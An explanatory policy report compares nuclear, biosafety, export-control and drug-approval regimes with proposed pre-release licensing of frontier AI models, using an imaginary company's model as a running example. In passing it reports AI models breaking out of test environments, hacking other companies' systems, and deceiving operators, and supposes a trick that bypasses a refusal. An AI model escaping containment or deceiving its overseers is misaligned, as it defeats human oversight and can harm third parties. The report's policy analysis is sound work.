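The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, sorts its nuclear facilities under its standard *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018). An accident could have serious consequences beyond the site boundary at a Category 1 facility, elsewhere on the site at a Category 2 facility, and only close to the material at a Category 3 facility. Facilities with less material fall below Category 3.

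Officials first categorize a facility mostly by comparing its radioactive inventory with threshold quantities, as the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1120-2005* (2005) describes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Category 3 threshold is 10 grams for one substance and 40 grams for another. A laboratory with 6 grams of the first and 20 grams of the second is under both thresholds, but it is in Category 3 because the fractions total more than 1 (6/10 + 20/40 = 1.1).

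The contractor that runs the laboratory must then maintain a "safety basis", according to the federal rule that CustomsMobile reprints. This means analysing what could go wrong and committing to controls such as filters, fire barriers or limits on how much material a room may hold. The department reviews the analysis and can fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons sites, adopted its own method of calculating the thresholds that sort facilities into categories. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal watchdog, concluded that the method was not technically justified for the materials at the department's sites. The method could place a facility in too low a category, and analysts might then overlook controls that workers and neighbours need.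 Experts still disagreed about the thresholds decades after physicists had learned to measure the hazard.

Commercial power reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. On the traditional route, a company first gets a permit to build a particular plant and later a licence to operate it. Drug companies can give a pill to 3,000 patients and count the bad outcomes, but reactors can't be tested that way, so much of the evidence is calculation, backed by tests of components. The company has to show, for example, that the emergency systems would cope if a large cooling pipe broke. The commission's engineers check the analysis and can demand changes. Its inspectors monitor the plant once it is running, and the commission can fine the operator, order a shutdown or revoke the licence.

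Biological laboratories have four biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health set out in a manual. Researchers at level 1 often work on an open bench, with microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. At level 4, which covers the Ebola virus, they wear air-supplied suits or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets. The level depends on the planned work as well as the organism, since growing large quantities or producing an aerosol raises the risk. The manual is guidance, but funders and regulations can make parts of it binding.

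The most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, come under stricter rules. A laboratory must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture before it may hold a select agent such as the anthrax bacterium. The FBI screens the people who will have access, and inspectors examine containment, security and records. The government can suspend or revoke the registration, and keeping a select agent without registration can be a crime.

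### Controlling who gets it

To sell the Army's missile to a foreign government, an American manufacturer would need permission from the State Department, which controls most military exports. The Commerce Department controls exports of many civilian goods with military uses, such as precise machine tools and some computer chips.

A machine-tool maker that wants to export first checks whether its product is on the US Commerce Department's control list, which describes restricted items in technical detail. It then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the sale needs a licence, the company submits those details, and officials approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale. Each decision covers one transaction. The destination matters, and a tool that can go to Canada without a licence may need one for China. An exporter that breaks the rules risks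 fines, loss of its export privileges and, if the violation was wilful, criminal prosecution.

Export law can also apply inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a confidential "is informed" letter, as it did with an AI developer in June 2026. Software already in wide circulation is generally exempt, presumably because a licence could do little to contain it.

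Under the Arms Trade Treaty, exporting states should assess how a buyer might misuse weapons. Governments also discussed suspending or revoking a licence when new information emerges, according to *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) by Control Arms, a coalition that campaigns for the treaty. Many member states still lack a comprehensive control list, although other laws, such as those on firearms, may fill part of the gap.

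Nuclear safeguards monitor material that a state already has. States without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors compare the declarations with what they can weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to detect removals between visits. In 1992 their samples were inconsistent with North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. The agency asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea refused, and the matter went to the Security Council. The inspectors had no power to make the government give up its plutonium, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

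### What these systems share, and how they differ from drug approval

Officials in these systems usually know roughly what the danger is before they review a case. They do not need a trial to learn that plutonium is toxic or that a warhead explodes. The danger also comes from a particular object or place, so inspectors can count the missiles or walk through the laboratory. Few people or organizations hold the most dangerous items, so an agency can visit all of them and get to know the people in charge. These conditions hold best for reactors and select agents, and much less well for rifles, which millions of people have, or for the technical knowledge that export law tries to control.

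The FDA has to find out through experiments whether a new drug is dangerous, then weigh the harm against the benefit to the same patients. This approach makes little sense for a missile designed to kill a tank's crew. Weapons testers check whether the missile hits its target and whether it might explode in storage, while guards and export officials are concerned with who can get hold of it. Good test results can make controlling access more important, because a missile that works is more attractive to thieves.

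Plutonium also needs guarding for as long as it exists, so custody has no equivalent of a drug's approval date. Inventory checks help with plutonium because a thief needs kilograms of it to make a bomb. They help much less with bacteria, because a thief could grow a new stock from a trace too small for anyone to notice it was gone. Pathogen rules therefore have to rely more on controlling who enters the rooms where pathogens are kept.

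## What do the certification proposals require, and what is the case for them?

People who want frontier models certified mostly agree on why the models should be checked before release, but agree much less on what should happen to a model that does badly.

### The case for checking before release

Larkfield, the imaginary company about to launch a model called Heron, knows far more about the model than anyone outside because it has the training records, the failed tests and the engineers who saw something odd in the logs. If Larkfield may launch unless officials can show that Heron is dangerous, they must rely on evidence that Larkfield holds and has little reason to hand over. An approval rule would instead require Larkfield to show that Heron is safe, and the company could not launch it while the evidence was missing or ambiguous.

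The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British discussion paper that draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends approval before release to shift the burden of proof in this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the groups that joined its letter to the Senate give a recent reason for the shift, complaining that AI companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

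A veto also gives companies a reason to produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. Larkfield could pay for a trial in which 200 novices try to plan the growth of a pathogen, half of them with Heron's help. Without a veto it probably won't, because a bad result would delay the launch and a good one would win few customers. If Larkfield can't sell Heron without the trial, it will run it, and other researchers may learn from the result. Carpenter and Ting's drug studies do not show how large this effect is.

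Some releases also cannot be undone. Larkfield can switch Heron off if it runs only on Larkfield's computers, but not once others have downloaded or stolen its parameters. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps in regulation.

In the worked example of drug delay, the harm needed to justify a one-year test doubles if regulators can withdraw the product in time to prevent half the damage. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so less harm is needed to justify testing it before release.

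The last argument is that a company may test too little because it would not bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose six more weeks of tests would cost Larkfield $200 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of a disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, but Larkfield is worth $50 billion and cannot lose more than that. The tests are therefore worth $1 billion to society (0.1% of $1 trillion) but only $50 million to Larkfield (0.1% of $50 billion), so Larkfield would launch without them. Making it liable for the damage would not change its decision, because it would go bankrupt before paying the full amount.

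Competition makes this worse, since a rival could launch during those six weeks. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for approval regulation, lists competitive pressure to skimp on safety among the reasons to regulate, along with weak corporate governance and the large rewards for stealing a model. If a rule requires testing, developers need not fear that it will cost them ground to rivals under the same rule.

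These arguments are strongest for rare, enormous, irreversible accidents. They are much weaker for a model that gives clumsy legal advice, because customers can complain or leave and courts can award damages that the company can afford. The arguments therefore support a narrow check for catastrophic dangers more than a general review of quality.

Supporters also think a check would be practical. Salvador points out that few companies can afford to build a frontier model and they all go through much the same stages, so a regulator would have a small number of familiar cases. The main precedent in *Certified Safe* is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft. When Salvador wrote, American commercial aviation had recorded two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That record somewhat overstates the case for certification, because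 pilots and air traffic controllers deserve part of the credit, and the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed abroad in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

In 2026 supporters could point to incidents. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. Because a model can break out of a test environment months before anyone sells it, such incidents support earlier checks more than a check at the point of sale. The letter to the Senate therefore asks for examination both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one.

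In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton of Third Way, a centrist think tank, bases a different argument on what the US government already does. He writes that the order restricting one company's model in June 2026 did not follow from any systematic evaluation. Officials therefore already have a veto in practice, and a statute would at least make them use it predictably and treat similar models alike. This argument should appeal even to people who distrust regulators, if they think the informal veto will last.

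Some in the industry now support mandatory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for government safety standards and for government testing of the most advanced models before release.

### What triggers a review

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S.2938, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Nextgov reported when the senators proposed it. Salvador also uses a compute threshold. The great advantage of such a threshold is that a developer such as Larkfield knows before it starts training whether the rule will apply.

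A fixed computation threshold becomes less reliable over time because developers can build more capable models with the same amount of computation each year. Salvador reports that the computation used in training had grown more than fourfold a year and that algorithms had improved at a similar pace. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, a developer can match a model that needed 10^26 operations with a sixteenth of that two years later, and the new model will fall below the threshold. Salvador counts this among the main difficulties and recommends research into better filters.

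Sexton would define covered models by both training volume and capability. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the policy paper that takes the weapons approach, would match safeguards to a model's hazard level. Hazard is closer to what worries people, but officials cannot grade a model until somebody has tested it, so a regulator would probably need a compute threshold, or something equally crude, to decide which models to test.

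The proposals also apply at different stages. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S.2938, defines deployment as a company giving anyone access to a model outside its own custody, including by releasing it openly. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have companies notify regulators of large training runs, but regulators would decide on approval before release. Salvador would require permission before training. The SAFE AI Act, a House bill from Representatives Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would have officials test models before internal use too, according to Hashim and colleagues.

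### Who tests, how long it takes and what the penalty is

S.2938 gives the testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would make the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, responsible for the standards and have independent auditors confirm that a model meets them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

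In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide says that testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might take national security expertise. The aide adds that an outside company might know more about testing whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment.

Sexton compares CAISI, the government's existing testing body, with private auditors called independent verification organizations, which the government would license. CAISI can get classified information more easily, and its authority would be simple to understand, but a government agency may be slow and a president could pressure it. Private auditors would be somewhat removed from politics, but they might approve models too readily because the companies they check would pay them. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on such organizations,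 while the SAFE AI Act puts government evaluators inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier praised the idea of independent monitors working within AI companies.

Any of these arrangements would need far more money than CAISI has. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and asks for at least $100 million a year. For comparison, the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. The institute proposes that large developers pay part of the cost.

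Speed is harder to settle, because Sexton writes that companies release frontier models on a timescale of months, whereas the FDA can take years to act. Much of Salvador's process takes place while the model is still training, so only the final experiments and the ruling would delay a launch. Sexton proposes that decisions to block or release a model be temporary, and reversible where possible. S.2938 gives the Energy Department 90 days to set up its programme but sets no deadline for testing any particular model. Most of the SAFE AI Act's requirements would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the act's biggest problem.

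S.2938 has the clearest penalty, a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The fine applies to companies that release a model without taking part in the programme, and to companies that refuse to give officials the code, training data or parameters they ask for. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, so Larkfield could owe the fine before it had anything to sell.

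Other sponsors have settled fewer details of enforcement. Cantwell's aide said that penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, but that enforcement would have to be negotiated. The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

### Heron under a drug-type design

Larkfield is planning a training run above the threshold, so under Salvador's process it applies for a Training Authorization. In the application, Larkfield describes Heron, gives a timetable, and forecasts what Heron will be able to do as training progresses. Officials verify the agreed safety and security measures before Larkfield starts, because even a half-trained model might be worth stealing.

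Officials then monitor the training. Suppose Larkfield forecast that Heron would solve 30% of a set of hacking problems halfway through training, but it solves 55%. Salvador recommends such estimates at intermediate checkpoints because they show how predictable a model's progress is. After a miss this large, officials would have good reason to ask for more tests.

In the meantime, the regulator and Larkfield draw up the Certification Basis, a list of requirements that Heron must meet before release, and Larkfield plans experiments for each one. One requirement might be that Heron gives novices no substantial help with growing a pathogen. Larkfield proposes the trial with 200 novices, in which half use Heron and half use a search engine. The regulator agrees, and they decide beforehand that Heron fails if the share of novices who produce workable plans is more than three percentage points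 higher in the Heron group.

Nine in 100 people produce a workable plan with Heron, compared with three in 100 with the search engine, so Heron fails by that rule. Larkfield retrains it to refuse more of these requests and repeats the trial with new volunteers, and the gap falls to one percentage point. Without a regulator, a company might have decided that the original six-point gap was tolerable and launched, or it might have run no trial at all.

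When Heron has met every requirement, the regulator issues instructions for continued safety and a deployment card, which sets the legal conditions for release. The card might let Larkfield sell access through its own servers but forbid it to publish the parameters. Much depends on the list of requirements, and Salvador names writing a comprehensive list and finding a reliable experiment for each item as two of the five major challenges.

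The Ada Lovelace Institute's version would extend oversight further into Heron's use after deployment. It is based on the FDA's oversight of the riskiest medical devices, which is similar to drug approval. If a hospital wanted to use Heron to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, a health regulator might have to approve that use separately. An ombudsman could take complaints. If serious harm came to light, the law could compel Larkfield, and any website hosting Heron, to restrict or withdraw it.

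Geoffrey Hinton's FDA-style proposal of October 2026 would add a requirement to spend at least around a billion dollars on showing that a model is safe. Salvador reported in 2024 that the most capable models cost over $100 million to train and projected that training one would cost a billion dollars by 2027. On those figures, proving that Heron is safe would cost about as much as training it. The minimum shows how much effort Hinton has in mind, but it is a poor rule on its own, because a company could spend a billion dollars on tests that miss the danger.

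### Heron under a weapons-type design

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would have officials assess how hazardous Heron is, rather than whether it is good enough to sell. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

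Suppose Heron's hacking ability puts it on the third of four levels, which requires Larkfield to keep the parameters on an isolated network and screen everyone who can reach them. Federal examiners already work in Larkfield's offices, with full access to its buildings and models. They find that 40 contractors can copy the parameters and that a simple trick gets around Heron's refusal to write attack software. They report both problems while they are still easy to fix.

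The examiners ignore Heron's mediocre medical advice because the framework restricts them to national security and keeps them out of business decisions. A regulator using the drug-type design might have caught the bad advice. It would also have considered the risk of the parameters being stolen, since Salvador requires security measures from before training until after release. The weapons-type design mainly adds on-site examiners who can see how Larkfield works from day to day.

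Suppose the Pentagon wants Heron to help plan air strikes. For high-risk military and intelligence uses, the framework requires a documented risk assessment and independent testing before deployment. Larkfield must tell the government about known risks, the limits of its own tests and any significant safety or security incident. If it knowingly hides a serious risk, it could face civil liability and penalties. The paper argues that legal protections written for traditional weapons can currently shield AI companies from liability when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risks.

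Larkfield might still sell Heron to the public before dealing with the 40 contractors. The framework gives no one explicit power to stop the sale. It takes hazard levels and resident inspectors from the older systems but leaves out the official permission that a reactor or an anthrax laboratory needs.

The American AI Security Act is a narrower proposal of the same type. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 18 September 2026. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release. The agency would evaluate whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills describes the review as mandatory but mentions no power to refuse a release. The NSA could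 still warn the company and the White House about dangers it found in secret tests. Those warnings may be quite valuable, but they would not make release depend on the agency's approval.

### Which proposals contain a veto?

A proposal contains a true veto if it would keep a model off the market when the evidence for its safety is inadequate, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. By that test, the proposals divide as follows.

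| Proposal | What triggers review | Evidence due | Who decides | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Release of a general-purpose model, and some high-risk uses | Documentation, risk assessment, outside audit | A regulator | No release |
| *Certified Safe* | Planned training above a compute threshold | Forecasts and security checks, then experiments for each requirement | A regulator | No training, or no release |
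| S.2938 | Training above 10^26 operations | Participation in tests, plus whatever material officials request | Nobody rules on the result | Release can go ahead |
| Third Way memo | Planned release of a model with high training volume and capability | Independent evaluation | CAISI or a licensed private auditor | No release |
| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a powerful model | Full access for the NSA | Unclear | Unclear |
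| Cantwell framework | Planned release of a model that the standards cover | Independent audit | An auditor applying NIST's standards | No release |
| Hinton's proposal | Planned release | Tests costing a billion dollars or more | An FDA-style regulator | No release |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | Hazard level | Safeguards that match the level | Federal examiners | No stated power over public sales |
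| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external use | Tests by government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Checks by independent verification organizations | A new Commerce Department regulator | No release |

Section 4 of S.2938 forbids a company to release a model unless it takes part in the testing programme and gives officials what they request. The programme then gives the company a formal report on the risks. The bill does not require the report to be favourable, although Nextgov's headline called it an approval framework. If Heron produced alarming results in every test, Larkfield could still release it the next day without being fined.

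The bill might still lead to a government veto over releases later. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which must recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The programme must also develop options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. Testing first makes some sense because officials would learn what the tests can detect before gaining the power to refuse a release. But in the meantime, the bill would give them no power to act on a bad result.

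Sexton writes in the memo that the goal is not to give the government a standing veto, but also that a model that fails review should not reach the public. That is a veto, even if a private auditor exercises it and the decision expires. The "audit" in Cantwell's framework is also stronger than an ordinary audit, because release depends on the auditor's finding, so the auditor is certifying the model.

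The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, Heron would then stay off the market. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as setting binding standards and letting the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. If Heron met the standards and the Secretary did not act, Larkfield could apparently release it. American drug law worked similarly until the 1962 amendments ended approval by default.

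Hashim and colleagues nevertheless call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills. A law's strictness depends on more than a veto over release. The bill would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. A company could get every model approved under the MONITOR Act without facing such a limit.

Several other proposals offer only an emergency stop. Under the FRONTIER Act, Sexton explains, a private auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The Act does not require anyone to approve a model before launch. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a bill that applies only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake and that would effectively let only the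 Commerce Department stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

An emergency stop would be useful if Larkfield discovered something terrible about Heron and launched it anyway. It would help less when evidence is missing, because officials would again have to show that Heron is dangerous, and a company that had never run the pathogen trial would have given them no evidence to use.

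## Is an AI model enough like a drug or a weapon to be licensed like one?

A regulator can keep Heron off the market only if it knows that Heron exists and who made it, and can stop people from releasing it anyway. The FDA can take most of this for granted. Carpenter and Ezell's conditions for workable drug approval include an identifiable product, identifiable firms, development that officials can see, some control over unlicensed activity, and tests that can measure the risk. They suspect that AI may fall furthest short on the tests. They do not conclude that approval regulation for AI is impossible. Some of these conditions did not exist for drugs either until regulation helped create them.

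### Which version did the regulator approve?

A blood-pressure pill sold ten years after approval contains the same molecule as the pill in the trials. Officials can therefore combine reports from thousands of patients, and a warning from one hospital applies to all the others.

Suppose officials approve Heron in March. In April, Larkfield fine-tunes it, training it further on a small set of examples, so that it answers chemistry questions better. In May, Larkfield gives it a web browser and software that lets it run its own programs for days. In June, customers can pay for Heron to work on a question for hours instead of seconds. In July, another company builds it into a product that helps hospitals decide which patients to see first. Only the April change altered Heron's parameters, but the May change may do far more to make it useful to a hacker.

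A compute threshold would catch none of this. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that they are all based only on training computation, so extra computation at the time of use doesn't count. Its example is a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers.

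Many people who modify a model do not work for its developer. By August 2025, they had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Most are presumably harmless, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites evidence that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the damage. If one of these versions helped someone commit a crime, officials would not know whether the original model or the other versions could give the same help.

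Reviewing every change would be hopeless. A rule based on the amount of computation used for a change would be easy to apply, but it would miss the April and May changes to Heron. Anthropic (2026) suggests a better trigger in its *Advanced AI Framework*, though for disclosure rather than licensing. A developer would have to publish a new account of its testing if a model was materially more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous area such as biological weapons, or if the developer released it with materially weaker safeguards. A licensing law could use the same two conditions. Heron would then go back for review if the browser and software made it much better at hacking, but not if a change only made its tone friendlier.

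Nobody knows whether a change is material until someone has tested it, and the developer has an interest in finding that it isn't. A workable rule would probably require a short, fixed set of tests after every substantial update, and a full review only if the results moved by more than an agreed margin. Larkfield might then have to repeat its trial with 200 novices only after a jump in Heron's biology scores. This rule would deal with Larkfield's own updates, but it would be less effective for the company selling to hospitals because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, companies that deploy other people's models often lack the expertise and access to test them as rigorously. It would have almost no effect on a hobbyist working at home.

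### What would it mean for Heron to work?

A drug's label states what the drug is for, so American law can require specific proof that it is effective, such as evidence that it lowers blood pressure more than a placebo does. The AI Now Institute points out that people don't agree on what counts as effectiveness for AI. It considers this a serious gap because AI will always do some harm and officials need to know whether the benefits outweigh that harm.

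Heron might be excellent at writing software and poor at giving medical advice, so no single trial would show whether it "works". Unlike a pill, Heron can also benefit its user while harming someone else. An employer who buys it to screen job applications saves time, while the applicants suffer from its mistakes.

The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's approach fits particular applications much better than the general model they are built on. A product built for hospitals has one use, so its maker could run a trial comparing how patients fare with and without it. For the underlying model, officials would have to anticipate everything that might go wrong in any use, which the institute thinks may be impossible.

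Regulators could also leave effectiveness out. Proposals to test only for catastrophic dangers already do so, and would regulate AI roughly as the United States regulated drugs between 1938 and 1962. This might not be a great loss, since the heavy costs Peltzman estimated came from the effectiveness requirement, not the safety review. But officials who never measured a model's benefits would not know what the public would lose if they refused to license it. They would have little basis for accepting a small, known risk, and might ask for more and more proof of safety.

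### Can officials see who is building what?

A regulator would have only a few frontier companies to watch, and they are easy to find. But their models are close in capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models on a single scale of capability and found the top ten within about 0.2 units of one another. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the gap between first and tenth was about four months of progress. Any of these companies could therefore lose its lead if a release were delayed by four months.

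Officials know much less about AI developers than they do about banks. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022 and that regulators see hundreds of figures on each bank every quarter. Regulation produced some of this openness, because regulated companies had to set up departments to keep records and answer officials' questions. A licensing law could have the same effect on large AI developers, but it would probably work less well on small ones, which cannot afford such departments.

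Large training runs are also hard to hide. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips to train, and that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies that supply computing power could detect unreported training runs.

But nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published normally secret data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts included three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The November model was well ahead of the best one on sale. The public learned of all three because Anthropic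 decided to publish the data, whereas the FDA has a file on a new drug before the first volunteer takes a dose.

Sales of AI models are also harder to control than sales of drugs. The AI Now Institute traces much of the FDA's power to its ability to stop companies from marketing an unapproved drug to doctors, without whom they cannot sell it. AI developers rarely need professionals to reach their customers, so regulators have no comparable point of control. Lawmakers could try to create one, for example by requiring cloud companies to check for a licence before hosting a model, but this would work only for models that need a large cloud company.

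### Falling costs

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that governments could not enforce a licence. Malicious developers would ignore the requirement, so officials would have to watch data centres for large training runs. Because the cost of training a model to any given level keeps falling, officials would have to watch ever smaller computers in more and more countries. Eventually too many people could afford to train such a model for monitoring to work, so licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

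*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times fewer arithmetic operations in 2019 than in 2012. The dollar cost probably fell further, because chips also improved, by about elevenfold over the same period if they followed Moore's law, and the two gains multiply.

Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed to Falcon, an open language model trained on 384 chips over 60 days, and put the cost at under $1 million. At the lowest rental price they quote, training would cost about $800,000 (384 × 60 × 24 hours × $1.44), but at the highest it would cost $2.3 million. Falcon was well behind GPT-4, the best model of the time, so it showed that abilities become cheap soon after they first appear, but not that anyone could match the best models cheaply.

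The fall in training costs now looks much faster. The image-classifier figure works out at about 1.7-fold a year, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They first compared models of different sizes that one company had built by the same method. This gave them k, the rise in capability for each unit of increase in the natural logarithm of training computation, which averaged 0.168. They then found that frontier models had gained another 0.297 units a year that extra computation did not explain. To get the same gain from computation alone, a developer would need to multiply it by

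exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is uncertain because k comes from only three families of Llama models. One family implies a fourfold yearly fall and another implies a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table shows what these rates would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall | Needed in one year | Needed in two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
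|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the sixfold rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $2.8 million in two years and under $500,000 in three, if the price of computation stays the same. Many universities and criminal groups could afford that.

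Researchers need computation to develop more efficient methods, so restricting it may slow their progress (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). But a licence for releasing models would not restrict computation, since licensed companies could go on experimenting.

### A threshold that frontier models already miss

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S.2938, may already be too high. Kaplan says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. The bill's testing programme would not have covered those models.

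Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew the same lesson. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying on this threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter notes that Anthropic's statement that most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs is consistent with its largest models having used more.

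Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25. At the sixfold rate, this tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that 10^25 was about 100 times below the level of leading models and would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that most of its new models were less than ten times above that threshold. Companies usually keep these figures secret, so even well-connected people must partly guess where to set thresholds.

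The worry about small developers is reasonable, but a second condition can address much of it. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A small company with an efficient and dangerous model would therefore be exempt. The framework also provides for reviewing the criteria every year and possibly switching to a threshold based on capability.

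A capability threshold would keep up with the danger, but it would not make the rule easier to enforce. If regulators cover every model that can help with a pathogen, they will have more developers to police each year as training gets cheaper. If they cover only the most capable models of the day, the number of companies will stay manageable, but abilities that needed a licence in 2026 will go unregulated by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument seems right about the first kind of rule. It is much weaker against the second, which would require the first companies to reach a dangerous ability to check it before release.

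### Open-weight and foreign models

Others may not take long to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. Benchmark scores may overstate some models' abilities, but the three estimates are close enough to suggest that "a few years" is now too long an estimate.

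If an American regulator held Heron for four months of tests, a Chinese model of similar ability might be free to download before Heron went on sale. But the delay could also slow some of the developers trying to catch up, because they could not train their own models on Heron's answers until they had access to it. Training on a stronger model's answers takes much less computation than starting afresh, though it is unclear how much of the catching up depends on it.

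Before release, an American company that wants to publish a model's parameters is as easy to regulate as any other company. Afterward, the regulator can control almost nothing, since even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, by Barnett's figures, and fit on a portable drive. According to AI Frontiers, some bills in Congress would have made even downloading an unlicensed open model a crime. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

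The United States could bar its hospitals, banks and cloud companies from using unlicensed foreign models. Most would obey, which would give foreign developers a reason to seek approval. The ban would not stop a criminal who runs an unlicensed model on rented chips abroad.

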